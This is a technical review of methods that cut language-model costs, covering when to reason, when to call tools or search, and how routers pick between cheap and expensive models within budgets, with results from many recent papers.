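A method can save tokens across a whole test but lose accuracy on the hardest problems. Shim and colleagues compared several methods by difficulty level on MATH-500, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. LC-R1, which trains a model to remove redundant reasoning, lowered accuracy by 1.9 points at level 1 and by 11.7 points at level 5. AdaptThink raised accuracy by 2.3 points at level 1 but lowered it by 5.8 points at level 5, where it used 63% fewer tokens. If most queries are easy, average accuracy will look fine even though users with hard problems get noticeably worse answers.

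Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, found the same pattern with a method that needs no training of the model at all. It works by making the model less likely to write words that start another round of checking, such as "wait". In one experiment they reduced these words by a fixed amount in a model with 7 billion parameters:

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.6%, 1,214 tokens | 92.0%, 3,955 | 50.0%, 13,008 |
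| Fixed reduction | 89.1%, 798 | 88.4%, 2,735 | 33.3%, 7,738 |
| DyCon | 91.1%, 880 | 92.0%, 3,216 | 53.3%, 10,906 |

The fixed reduction lowered accuracy more on harder tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, which is a small sample, but the loss of five problems there is much larger than the changes on the other tests.

DyCon avoids this loss by adjusting the reduction as the model works. A linear formula uses the model's internal activations at the end of each reasoning step to estimate how much reasoning remains. DyCon strongly suppresses the checking words when the estimate is low and mostly leaves them alone when it is high. Fitting the formula took only 600 mathematics problems. The gate's decision can therefore change partway through a problem, which is not possible with a single mode token.

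The estimate predicts how much the model will write rather than how much it needs to, so a model that habitually overthinks easy problems could make them look hard. Tu and colleagues tried removing examples with redundant reasoning before fitting the formula, but that made DyCon perform worse. DyCon's savings are also mostly modest compared with those of the trained gates, ranging from 4% to 41% on the mathematics tests, though accuracy rarely fell.

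### Larger models and other subjects

Most of this evidence comes from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. *AdaptThink* lists both as limitations of its experiments. The commercial models most people use are far larger, and much of what they are asked is not mathematics.

The largest models in these tests have 32 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues trained one of them, Qwen3-32B, to choose its mode and tested it on programming and graduate-level science questions. It still reasoned on 92% of the questions. It used 17% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 62.7% to 59.7%, which is a poor trade for many uses. DyCon did better on QwQ-32B, a different model of the same size. It cut tokens by 14% on programming and 26% on graduate-level science, with the same or slightly higher accuracy.

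When2Think shows more directly how a gate works outside the subject it was trained on. Shim and colleagues tested the small model on 1,300 questions from 13 disciplines. In mathematics, it answered directly about a third of the time. In the other subjects, it reasoned on 97% to 99% of questions, and in law, history, philosophy, economics and health it never answered directly, even when the questions were easy. It was still three to five points more accurate than the original model and used 8% to 16% fewer tokens. So training shortened the model's reasoning in other subjects too, but rarely led it to skip reasoning there.

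Other results are more encouraging. Xu and colleagues' model answered 31% of graduate-level science questions directly, although it was trained mainly on mathematics. It reached 50.4% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for always reasoning, and used half as many tokens. In *Think or Not?* (2025), models with 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to skip reasoning on questions about images and on an agent task, and they skipped more of it as training went on. Switching modes may also affect safety. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues report in *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) that their method raised the rate of harmless responses on safety tests by up to 21.7%.

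Open-ended requests are harder to train for because every reward described here depends on knowing whether the answer was right, and no program can check a business plan or a letter of condolence that way. Shim and colleagues leave such tasks to future work. A second language model could grade the answers, but if it scored longer ones higher, the gate would learn to reason too often. Even for questions with clear answers, a fair test needs easy and hard ones scored separately, as in the paired sets that Aggarwal and colleagues built. Otherwise, a gate that always reasons will look good on AIME, and one that never does will look good on grade-school arithmetic.

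## Deciding whether a tool call is needed

DOVA decides whether to use tools in its written deliberation step. In May 2026, Sun and colleagues tested this kind of step on When2Tool, a set of tasks they built for the purpose. Asking a model to reason about whether it needed a tool led it to make fewer tool calls, but it skipped some that it needed. A simple classifier that used the model's activations did better.

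### The When2Tool tasks

When2Tool has 18 environments, each a family of tasks with its own tools, such as a calculator, a document search or a program that runs code. In three of them, the task is a chain of three steps, and each answer feeds into the next. The environments cover three kinds of need at three levels of difficulty:

| Kind of need | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I compute this? | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | The product of two 11- and 12-digit numbers, minus a third |
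| Do I know this? | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | The year of the Accord of Velmorath |
| Can I execute this reliably? | The output of a program that prints the length of "hello" | The output of a program that adds the squares of 1 to 5 | The output of a program that goes round a loop 111 times |

The Accord of Velmorath never happened. It exists only in the tool's database, so no model can have learned the date.

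Sun and colleagues first ran six open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, without any tools. On average, the models solved 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. But the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 37% of the easy tasks, so many of its tool calls on them were justified.

### Prompts that discourage tool calls

When the models had tools but no advice about when to use them, they used tools by default. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task, and used tools no more often on the medium and hard ones.

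Adding "only if necessary" to the prompt had almost no effect. Telling the models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls, but it also reduced accuracy. Qwen3-14B made 54% fewer calls, and its accuracy fell from 93.7% to 77.3%.

These are the averages for all six models on the tasks without chains, compared with giving no advice. The last two columns divide the accuracy lost by the number of calls saved per task:

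| Method | Calls saved per task | Accuracy lost (points) | Points lost per call saved, easy | Points lost per call saved, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use sparingly" | 0.46 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 31.5 |
| "Use sparingly", after reasoning about need | 1.00 | 19.7 | 8.8 | 34.7 |
| "Do not use any tools" | 0.71 | 28.7 | 25.2 | 60.4 |
| Classifier reading activations | 0.48 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Sun and colleagues are slightly too harsh in calling the effect of the prompts indiscriminate, because the models do show some selectivity. Forbidding tools on a random share of tasks would lose about 40 points per call saved, while "use sparingly" loses 18. A saved call is also bound to lose more points on hard tasks, because tools help most there. The clearer sign of trouble is that the prompt removed 0.35 calls per hard task, compared with 0.55 per easy task, when a good gate would remove very few calls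 from hard tasks.

### Asking the model to reason about need first

The closest thing to DOVA's deliberation step was an instruction to reason, before acting, about whether the task needed a tool. Combined with the instruction to "use sparingly", this reduced the harm from skipping calls on easy tasks. It didn't help on hard tasks, because the models still skipped calls they needed.

Those averages include failures to produce a valid tool call, which have little to do with judging whether one is needed. With the instruction to reason first, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 83.1% to 47.9% and Llama-3.1-8B from 79.5% to 31.2%, because their output announced a tool call but never included a valid one. A system that reads the deliberation and starts the tool itself might avoid this.

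Reasoning first looks better on the Qwen models if the prompt doesn't also tell them to use tools sparingly. Without that instruction, it cut Qwen3-14B's tool calls by 28% and lowered its accuracy from 93.7% to 92.0%. It cut Qwen3-4B's calls by 52%, but accuracy fell from 89.2% to 83.4%. The reasoning also uses tokens on every task, which the tool call count doesn't include.

In a second, less successful test, Liu and colleagues asked their agent, which answers questions about images, to report whether a tool was worthwhile. Its tool calls rose from 2.73 to 5.88 per question, its token use rose by 26%, and its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 60.0%. A deliberation step may therefore help or seriously harm performance depending on the model and the wording, and a developer can't tell which without measuring it.

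### A probe and an opening sentence

The classifier in the table is Sun and colleagues' linear probe. To get training labels, they had each model attempt 900 tasks without tools and marked the ones it got wrong as needing a tool. They then trained the probe to predict these failures from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 when trained on 900 tasks, and still exceeded 0.81 when trained on only 90. It also scored at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so it was doing more than separating easy tasks from hard ones.

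The software acts on the prediction by writing the first sentence of the model's reply. If the predicted need for a tool is below a threshold, that sentence is "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it is "I need to use a tool for this question." The model writes the rest of the reply and can still do the opposite of what the first sentence says. A developer who wants fewer tool calls can raise the threshold.

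With the threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points of accuracy on average, but the change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. The probe probably contributed little to that gain. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only reduced the 70B model's calls from 2,976 to 2,804, so which of the two sentences it got had little effect. The gain seems to have come from having an opening sentence at all.

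The probe's advantage over written reasoning is also smaller than the table suggests, at least on the Qwen models. The fair comparison is at a similar number of calls, without the "use sparingly" prompt:

| Model | Reasoning first | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 83.4%, 1,024 calls | 84.8%, 1,026 calls |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.0%, 1,589 calls | 94.1%, 1,509 calls |

A lead of one or two points is still worth having, since the probe adds almost no delay and no tokens.

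If developers can't see a model's activations but can see its next-token probabilities, they can ask it whether it can solve the task without tools and use the probability of "no" as the score. On Qwen3-4B, this gave 87.1% accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task, compared with 90.4% accuracy for the probe. Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 worked poorly for controlling tool calls, because it gave so many tasks the same rating that several thresholds produced identical results.

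Sun and colleagues' evidence shows that the activations contain information that predicts failure, which is a narrower finding than their conclusion that models already know when they need a tool and fail to act on it. Part of that information may be how hard the task looks. They trained another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without any record of what Qwen3-4B got wrong. It reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, against 84.8% with 0.46 for the original probe. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the kind of general difficulty estimate that Moran and Whiting found models share. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out surface cues.

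### Why models call tools they don't need

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations: models misjudge what they can do unaided, and training rewards correct answers without penalizing tool calls. Under the value-of-computation rule, a call with no penalty is worth making whenever it raises the chance of a right answer, even by one in ten thousand.

The second explanation has the better evidence. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a code tool, rewarding only correct answers, and its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. The trained models also exceeded the researchers' estimate of how many calls a correct solution could reasonably take. For this estimate, the researchers found the largest number of calls in any correct answer out of 1,024 attempts at each problem, then averaged these numbers over the problems.

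The first explanation is less convincing as a cause of overuse, because the mistakes go both ways. A model that merely underrated itself would call tools too often on easy problems, but it would hardly skip them on problems it can't solve, as Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often did. On grade-school mathematics, six frontier models averaged 0.53 calls on problems they could usually solve alone and 0.58 on the others. Their tool use barely depended on need. (They also differed greatly from one another. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem and DeepSeek-V3.2 made 0.98.)

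If need isn't driving the decision, something else in the prompt must be. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) traced this influence inside the model in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, using pairs of coding requests that differed by one verb. Qwen3-8B began a tool call when asked to "write" a function, but replied in ordinary text when asked to "discuss" the same function. The researchers kept 500 pairs in which the verb had this effect.

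They then averaged the difference in activations between the two versions, at one layer of the network, over 300 of the pairs. This gave them a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers they could add to or subtract from the activations. On the other 200 pairs, adding it made the model call a tool on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped the call on every "write" request. The same direction, rescaled, also controlled calls for web searches, database queries and emails. Its effect was weaker in long customer-service runs with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting it stopped 37% of calls and adding it triggered a call in 70% of the turns that would otherwise have been plain text. A random direction of the same size had almost no effect.

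The default of calling a tool comes from the part of the prompt that explains how to format a tool call. With the full prompt and a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 85%. Without the formatting instructions it fell to almost zero, and with only those instructions it was close to 100%, even for requests to discuss. Verbs such as "discuss" work by suppressing this default. Gong and colleagues found the same pattern in seven models with 4 to 24 billion parameters.

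A model given instructions for calling tools tends to call them unless the wording of the request suppresses the calls. A hard sum and an easy one can have the same wording, so this tendency fits the flat rates of tool use that Zeng and colleagues measured. But Gong and colleagues didn't test whether any of the calls were needed. Nobody has yet shown how the signal that Sun and colleagues read from the activations relates to the direction that starts a call. If the two are separate, that would explain how a model can contain good information about whether it needs a tool and not use it.

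### Training a model to be selective

Training a model on good examples doesn't seem to be enough to teach it when to call a tool. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on direct answers for tasks it could solve alone and on tool use for the rest. Its accuracy rose slightly, but with 6,000 examples it made 1.00 calls per task, up from 0.94 before training.

Training on comparisons between solutions with few and many tool calls works better. Zeng and colleagues paired solutions to the same problem, one with at most one call and one with many, and trained models to prefer the first. ReTool, a 32-billion-parameter model already trained to use tools for mathematics, made 82.8% fewer calls and became about three points more accurate. Qwen3-8B, which had overused tools less to begin with, made 22.7% fewer calls.

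They also changed the reward so that a correct answer lost 0.05 points for each tool call, up to 16 calls. Even with the maximum penalty, a correct answer scored well above a wrong one. Across three mathematics tests, calls per problem fell from 5.1 to 1.7 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 in a 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell by about a point in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger one.

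Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that a penalty of this kind can't work properly. If it is heavy, the model gives up calls it needs. If it is light, it gets lost among the much larger differences between right and wrong answers. They therefore score accuracy and economy separately. A correct attempt with *T* tool calls gets an economy score of

$$\frac{1}{T+1}$$

and training compares this score only with those of other correct attempts at the same question. Suppose that four of sixteen attempts are right, two without any calls, one with one call and one with three. Their economy scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so training favors the first two. If every correct attempt at a question used exactly one call, the scores would all be equal and nothing would push the model to drop the tool. Wrong attempts get no credit for being quick.

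They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run code or search. These are its average scores on five tests, by the weight given to economy, where accuracy has a weight of 1:

| Weight on economy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 75.4% |
| 0.10 | 76.5% |
| 0.15 | 77.7% |
| 0.20 | 75.8% |

Yan and colleagues report that tool use fell from 98% to 2%. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because it depends on a weight that did best on the same tests, and most of it disappears at a weight of 0.20. Their argument against penalties also looks overstated, since the light penalty that Zeng and colleagues used cut calls by about two-thirds. That penalty may have done some harm on difficult problems. The smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 40.0% to 35.8%, but with only 30 problems, the drop could be chance.

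### Checking each call before it runs

A developer who cannot train the model or see its activations can still intercept its tool calls. Liu and colleagues' ToolGate does this with a small classifier. When the agent proposes a call, the classifier takes as input the text of the run so far, the call, the step number and the type of tool. It then either allows the call or returns a message that the call was skipped.

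A model may not recover from a bad tool result, which is one reason to decide whether a call is needed before making it. Liu and colleagues took photographs containing a known object and inserted a false message from a detection tool saying that the object wasn't there. The agent's probability that it could see the object was 0.99 with a correct message and 0.14 with the false one. Telling the agent to distrust tools that contradicted the image raised the probability only to 0.46.

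The gate saved a lot without lowering average accuracy:

| Agent and gate | Accuracy | Calls per question | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, no gate | 70.8% | 2.73 | 100% |
| Gate trained on other image questions | 71.2% | 1.00 | 64% |
| Gate trained on the same tests | 72.5% | 1.02 | 67% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no gate | 75.2% | 1.34 | 100% |
| Gate trained on other image questions | 75.3% | 0.20 | 69% |

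These results are surprising because the classifier is weak, with an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.67 at identifying the calls that turned a wrong answer into a right one. The tools were probably contributing very little. At a stricter threshold, the smaller agent made nearly 90% fewer calls (0.31 per question) and still scored 71.5%, above the version with no gate, so the gate didn't have to choose calls well. A comparison with skipping calls at random would show how much the classifier's choices help. The closest test to this is a gate that used only the type of tool, which scored 72.1% with 1.34 calls per question.

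### When to search for documents

DOVA's gate mainly controls search, and researchers were studying when to search before agents with many tools were common. They called this *adaptive retrieval*. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues found that retrieved documents helped most with questions about obscure subjects and could mislead a model about famous ones, so they retrieved documents only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. *Self-RAG* (2023) trained a model to write a special token when it should retrieve. *Adaptive-RAG* (2024) used a small classifier to sort questions into those that needed no search, one search or several.

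Sun and colleagues tested their probing method on this problem with Qwen3-4B and six sets of factual questions, training a new probe for each set. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.84, well below the scores on When2Tool. This is unsurprising, because an invented treaty is easier to recognize as unfamiliar than a real one the model has only partly learned.

The probe cut searches the most on questions that combine several facts. On 250 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, it cut searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. On another dataset, 2WikiMultihopQA, it cut searches from 670 to 297 and raised accuracy from 36.4% to 39.2%.

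A much simpler change, stating in the prompt that tool use was mandatory, cut searches by about as much. The model made 367 searches on the first set and 312 on the second, with accuracy of 26.0% and 36.0%. This instruction involves no judgement about whether a search is needed. Without it, the model made about three searches per question, so most of the reduction under either method probably came from ending repeated searches. The probe was about three points more accurate, a difference of seven or eight questions, but its thresholds were chosen for their results on those same questions.

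Questions that usually take one search are a better test of whether to search at all. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, one threshold cut searches by 39% and lowered accuracy from 69.6% to 68.0%. On Natural Questions, which come from real search-engine queries, a 26% cut lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 40.8%. Both results beat forbidding searches on a random share of the questions, but for a research assistant, the searches saved on Natural Questions don't justify the lost accuracy.

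### What counts as needing a tool

Sun and colleagues say a task needs a tool if the model fails without one. This is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that the tool would help. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the six sets of factual questions, Qwen3-4B was right only about 20% of the time even when it searched. Most of those questions count as needing a search, but searching didn't help with most of them. Liu and colleagues' definition, based on how much the call improves the chance of a right answer, would handle these cases correctly, but that improvement can't be measured directly.

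A user may also need a search even when the model can answer correctly without one, for example to get a source to cite in a report. Correct answers can also go out of date. The model may name the right prime minister when the developer trains the probe, but that name may be out of date a month later, and the probe would still skip the search because it was trained on the earlier correct answers.

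Each label also applies to only one model, because a task that Qwen3-1.7B fails may be trivial for a larger one. A developer who changes models therefore has to collect new labels and train the probe again. Nearly all the gates here ran on open models, most of them with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest commercial models can do far more without tools. GPT-5.2 makes only one call per ten simple problems, so a gate can prevent few calls on arithmetic. But a larger model has no advantage on questions about events that happened after its training ended.

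## Choosing between cheap and expensive models

A query that needs no tool may still need a better model, and better models can cost far more. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) compared 13 large models on ten tests. On the questions held back for evaluation, GPT-5 averaged 66.0% and cost $125.60, about 18 times as much as Qwen3-235B, which averaged 55.7% and cost $6.93. On a broad knowledge test, though, GPT-5's lead was under five points. A router is designed to use the more expensive model only for queries where it helps.

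### How a router scores each model

A router first passes the query through a text encoder, a neural network that turns it into a list of several hundred numbers. Queries with similar meanings get similar lists. From this list, a predictor estimates each model's chance of answering correctly. It learns to do so from past queries that every model attempted, with a record of which models got each one right. The router then subtracts a weighted cost and picks the model with the highest score. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, write the score of model *m* as

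$$U_m = (1-\lambda)\,p_m - \lambda\,c_m$$

where *p* is the predicted chance of a right answer, *c* is the cost on a common scale, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts, and at λ = 1 only cost does.

Suppose a small model costs 0.05, a large one costs 1, and the developer sets λ to 0.1. With invented predictions for two queries, the scores are:

| Query | Small model: chance | Small model: score | Large model: chance | Large model: score | Choice |
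|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the first Moon landing | 97% | 0.868 | 99% | 0.791 | Small |
| Competition mathematics problem | 40% | 0.355 | 80% | 0.620 | Large |

If the developer cares more about cost and raises λ to 0.4, the scores for the mathematics problem become 0.22 and 0.08, and the small model gets both queries.

This is the value-of-computation rule again, with the value of a right answer set at (1 − λ)/λ. When λ is 0.1, a right answer is worth nine times what the large model costs.

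The predictor can be very simple. A *nearest-neighbor* router finds the past queries most similar to the new one and counts how often each model answered them correctly. If the large model answered nine of the ten nearest queries correctly, its predicted chance of answering the new one correctly is 90%.

### Cascades, and two early systems

Unlike a router, a cascade scores the cheap model's answer before deciding whether to call the strong model. That answer can reveal problems that the query didn't, such as a missing step in a proof. But each escalated query incurs the cost and delay of both models, as Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026) also point out in *R2-Router*. At the prices in the example, the extra cost is trivial. If the cheap model cost half as much as the strong one, though, a cascade that escalated more than half its queries would cost more than always calling the strong model.

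In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that FrugalGPT, the best-known cascade, could match GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. RouteLLM, a 2024 router trained on people's preferences between models' answers, more than halved costs in some tests without lowering quality.

Li and colleagues retrained both methods to choose between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5. Their results also make it possible to work out what random mixing of the two models would achieve at the same cost:

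| Policy | Average accuracy | Cost | Random mixing at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B alone | 55.7% | $6.93 | |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 | 60.2% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 alone | 66.0% | $125.60 | |

FrugalGPT did slightly worse than random mixing. On a set of very hard exam questions, it cost $37, nearly as much as GPT-5 alone ($40). On a programming test, it cost only $4, compared with $18 for GPT-5, but it scored 65.7% to GPT-5's 85.7%, so its scorer must have accepted many wrong programs.

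RouteLLM was more accurate than GPT-5 and 11% cheaper. Nearly all the gain in accuracy came from two tests on which Qwen3-235B beat GPT-5. The 11% saving is useful but far below the original figures. Those figures came from older models with different prices, so the gap doesn't show they were wrong. Li and colleagues ran each method at its default threshold, and another threshold might have done better.

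### Twenty-one routers with nearly the same score

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods under the same conditions on five benchmarks in June 2026, and most of the advances that developers had reported over earlier routers disappeared. The top five methods averaged between 76.79% and 77.01%. Nearest-neighbor lookup came second, ahead of far more elaborate methods. The best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle that always picks a model that answers the query correctly, if there is one.

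Li and colleagues had found similar results in January with 20 small models, of about 7 billion parameters each, on 15 tests. Choosing a model at random scored 48.8%, the best single model 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and the oracle 91.6%. The best router, Avengers, uses a ready-made text encoder and needs no neural network training. It sorts past queries into 64 groups by similarity and looks up which model did best in each group.

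They also tested one commercial router, OpenRouter's automatic model selection, which chose from its own list of models. On the nine tests it could run, it averaged 49.7%, while GPT-5, which was on its list, averaged 65.6%. The router cost 23% less, but few customers would accept a loss of 16 points for that. The comparison covered only one product, with the models it offered in December 2025, so it is weak evidence about commercial routers in general.

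Lu and colleagues argue that routers learn which model is better overall, not which model will get a particular query right. On hard queries, which no more than about 30% of the models answered correctly, the correct models were spread fairly evenly across the pool, but the routers kept choosing the overall leaders in almost the same proportions as on all queries. Hard queries made up between 9% and 43% of each benchmark and accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap to the oracle.

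Good routers can choose different models for the same query, and in one benchmark they did so on up to 70% of queries. Their accuracy barely differs because, on those queries, each router's choice is better about as often as it is worse.

Routers get some information from the query, mostly its subject. In Li and colleagues' experiment with small models, a hypothetical router that knew only which benchmark each question came from, and always used the best model for that benchmark, would have scored 73.1%. The best real router came within about a point of this. Knowing the subject can help a lot when an otherwise strong model is weak in that subject. GPT-5 fixed only 16.7% of the software bugs in one benchmark, and the best router for the large models reached 35.2% by sending those tasks to other models.

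More training improves routers only slightly. Lu and colleagues increased the training queries for eight routers from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger encoder, and trained the encoder along with the rest of the router. Together, these changes added 1.24 points on average and left the routers 13.27 points below the oracle. The larger encoder contributed almost nothing. A nearest-neighbor router that used the same data and encoder, without training the encoder, matched the eight routers' average.

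### Why an oracle overstates what is possible

A router has to choose a model without the oracle's information about which answers will be right. Suppose two models each answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. There is a 75% chance that at least one of them is right, so the oracle scores 75% on average, but no router can do better than 50%.

Multiple-choice tests make this worse. If 20 models guess at random among four options, at least one is right 99.7% of the time. On graduate-level science questions with four options, Li and colleagues' 20 small models had an oracle score of 97.0%. The best of them scored 59.3%, and some of that difference is surely luck.

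Lu and colleagues checked for luck by having the models answer each query ten times and counting the majority result. The oracle's score on their own benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so random variation between runs explains little of the gap. But this check can't detect a model that gives the same answer to a query every time for a bad reason and happens to be right.

*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, August 2026) distinguishes the oracle's gain over the best single model from the gain of the best possible router that sees only the query. That router's gain is somewhere between zero and the oracle's, but nobody knows where. A real router may gain less than either. Its failure doesn't prove that the query lacks the necessary information, because a better router might find it.

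They ran eight models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four tests:

| Test | Best single model | Best router | Oracle | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 87.3% | 88.7% | 97.0% | 14.4% |
| Sentence completion | 65.7% | 68.3% | 93.7% | 9.3% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 66.0% | 67.5% | 86.0% | 7.5% |
| General knowledge | 60.7% | 63.0% | 91.3% | 7.6% |

By the same calculation, the best routers in *LLMRouterBench* recovered 17% of the gap with small models and 13% with large ones. The mathematics test isn't multiple-choice, so picking the right option by luck can't explain its 20-point gap. The routers' gains are also uncertain because each test has only 200 to 300 questions. After Shihab and colleagues corrected for having picked the best of eleven policies, they couldn't rule out a gain of zero on any test.

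Lu and colleagues suggest giving the router part of each model's answer, as a cascade does. That might help, but the evidence so far is not very encouraging. Shihab and colleagues tried a checker that read the answers of all eight models. It reached 89.3% on school science, barely above the best router, and did not succeed on the other tests. Running all eight models also removes any saving.

### Why routers overpay

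Some routers treat cost as a limit instead of subtracting it. The developer sets a maximum price per query, and the router picks the model with the highest predicted accuracy within that limit. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, gradually raised the limit on a benchmark with 11 models. Several routers ended up sending almost every query to GPT-4, the most expensive model. An oracle that chose the cheapest of the equally good models used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries.

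On 95% of the queries, the router could choose between models that did equally well at different prices. It picks the one with the higher predicted accuracy, even if the difference is tiny. If it predicts 93% for GPT-4 and 92% for a cheaper model on every easy query, it picks GPT-4 every time, even though both would have been right. The router can't act on this preference when a low price limit rules out GPT-4, but it sends the easy queries to GPT-4 once the developer raises the limit.

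To find where the preference comes from, Lai and colleagues split each router's scores into the model's average score over all queries and the part that varied with the query. Three kinds of router preferred the expensive model in 93% to 99% of these ties when they used only the averages, but in 46% to 49%, close to chance, when they used only the part that varied. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation well, since a router that scores models mainly by their overall quality tends to choose the best one overall unless price counts against it.

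A cost penalty on every query doesn't fully solve the problem. When Lai and colleagues trained a router with one, it never reached the accuracy of the strongest model. Their own router, EquiRouter, learns to rank models by accuracy and uses price only to break ties. On four benchmarks, it matched the strongest model at 5% to 22% lower cost. Removing the tie-breaking rule raised the cost of matching the strongest model by at most 1.5% of that model's cost, so most of the saving must come from other parts of the design.

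### Choosing the length of the answer too

Routers can still save money without losing accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, the large-model version of Avengers matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, and its most accurate setting beat GPT-5 by 2.6 points. Randomly mixing GPT-5 with weaker models could not achieve either result.

The largest savings come from letting the router choose the answer's length as well as the model. A strong model that writes 100 tokens may cost less than a weak one that writes 2,000, but most routers assign each model a single price for a given query. Xue and colleagues' R2-Router predicts how good each model's answer would be at 16 different lengths. It picks the best combination of model and length, and adds an instruction such as "use at most 100 tokens" to the query. If a query needs a long answer, the predicted quality at short lengths is low, so the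 router allows more tokens or chooses another model.

Tests of R2-Router used 15 open-weight models and questions from six benchmarks. It reached an average quality of 0.8 out of 1 at a fifth to a quarter of the cost of other routers. Asking for shorter answers doesn't by itself explain the savings, because even with an instruction to be concise, the other routers needed 68% to 70% of the strongest model's usual cost to match its quality, while R2-Router needed 25%. A language model graded the answers, but R2-Router also led on a public benchmark that checks answers against an answer key.

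A developer may be able to get part of this saving without a router by putting a fixed length limit on one strong model. That would be a good baseline for any router that controls length.

### Staying within a budget

A developer with $100 a month to spend has to limit total spending, which is a different problem from finding a good trade-off on each query. Nobody knows the cost of a call until the answer is complete, and one very long answer can use up the money meant for many later tasks.

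*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which average cost is a poor guide to choosing a model. A risky model always succeeds and usually costs 1, but one time in five it costs 9. A predictable model always costs 4 and succeeds 75% of the time. The budget is 7.5, and service stops once spending reaches it, though the last answer still counts. The risky model has both a higher success rate and a lower average cost, 2.6. But with three tasks left, using the predictable model first and the risky one for the rest solves 2.55 tasks on average, while using the risky model throughout solves 2.44. Saving the risky model for later helps here because a cost of 9 ends service, and fewer tasks are lost if that happens near the end.

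Their router, published in November 2026, therefore uses a cautious upper estimate of what each call will cost. It also adjusts the weight it gives to cost as the money runs down, and decides whether to retry a failed task. With 2.5 cents for 400 mathematics problems, it solved 216 on average, while the best rival solved 101. With the same budget for graduate-level science questions, it solved 85 and the best rival solved 30. At the largest budgets, its lead over other budget-aware routers shrank to three to five tasks, so budget-aware routing is most useful when money is very short. It also needs a reliable way to check each answer, which is available for mathematics and programming tasks but not for many others.

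Qin and colleagues compared their router with OpenRouter's as well. On programming problems, theirs solved 682 for $0.81, and OpenRouter's default setting solved 623 for $22.86. (The first figure covers only the test phase and the second covers a complete run, so the comparison is not exact.)

*MeterRouter* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) sets a budget for each query and has a router build a team of agents within it. The router adds one agent at a time, choosing its role, its model and which earlier agents' work it reads. After each agent finishes, the router subtracts the actual cost from the budget and decides whether to add another. It stayed within budget on at least 99.98% of queries. Averaged over five benchmarks, it scored 66.72%, against 66.80% for the most accurate rival, and cost 82% less.

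Choosing between models was the smaller part of this gain. A version limited to one model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 3.2 points lower, while a version that could choose its models but had a fixed team scored 7.0 to 7.5 points lower. Price was an unreliable sign of strength, since gpt-oss-120b working alone averaged 62.5% at less than half the cost of MiniMax-M3, which averaged 53.4%.

### Costly mistakes and outdated routers

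Sending an easy query to an expensive model wastes a little money, but a cheap model can get a hard query wrong, and some wrong answers do far more harm than others. If the expensive model costs one cent more per query and is right two percentage points more often, it is worth using when a right answer is worth more than 50 cents. A right answer to a trivia question is probably worth less than that, and a right answer about a drug dose is almost certainly worth more, but a router with a single λ treats the two questions alike. The developer could set a lower λ for medical queries if the router can recognize them.

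A router can also perform well on average while serving one group of users poorly. If it learns that queries on some topic rarely benefit from the strong model, everyone who asks about that topic gets the weaker one. Shihab and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and model choice for each type of task, to see whether cost-cutting sends any type disproportionately to a weaker model. Misrouting can also send a risky request to a model with weaker safeguards.

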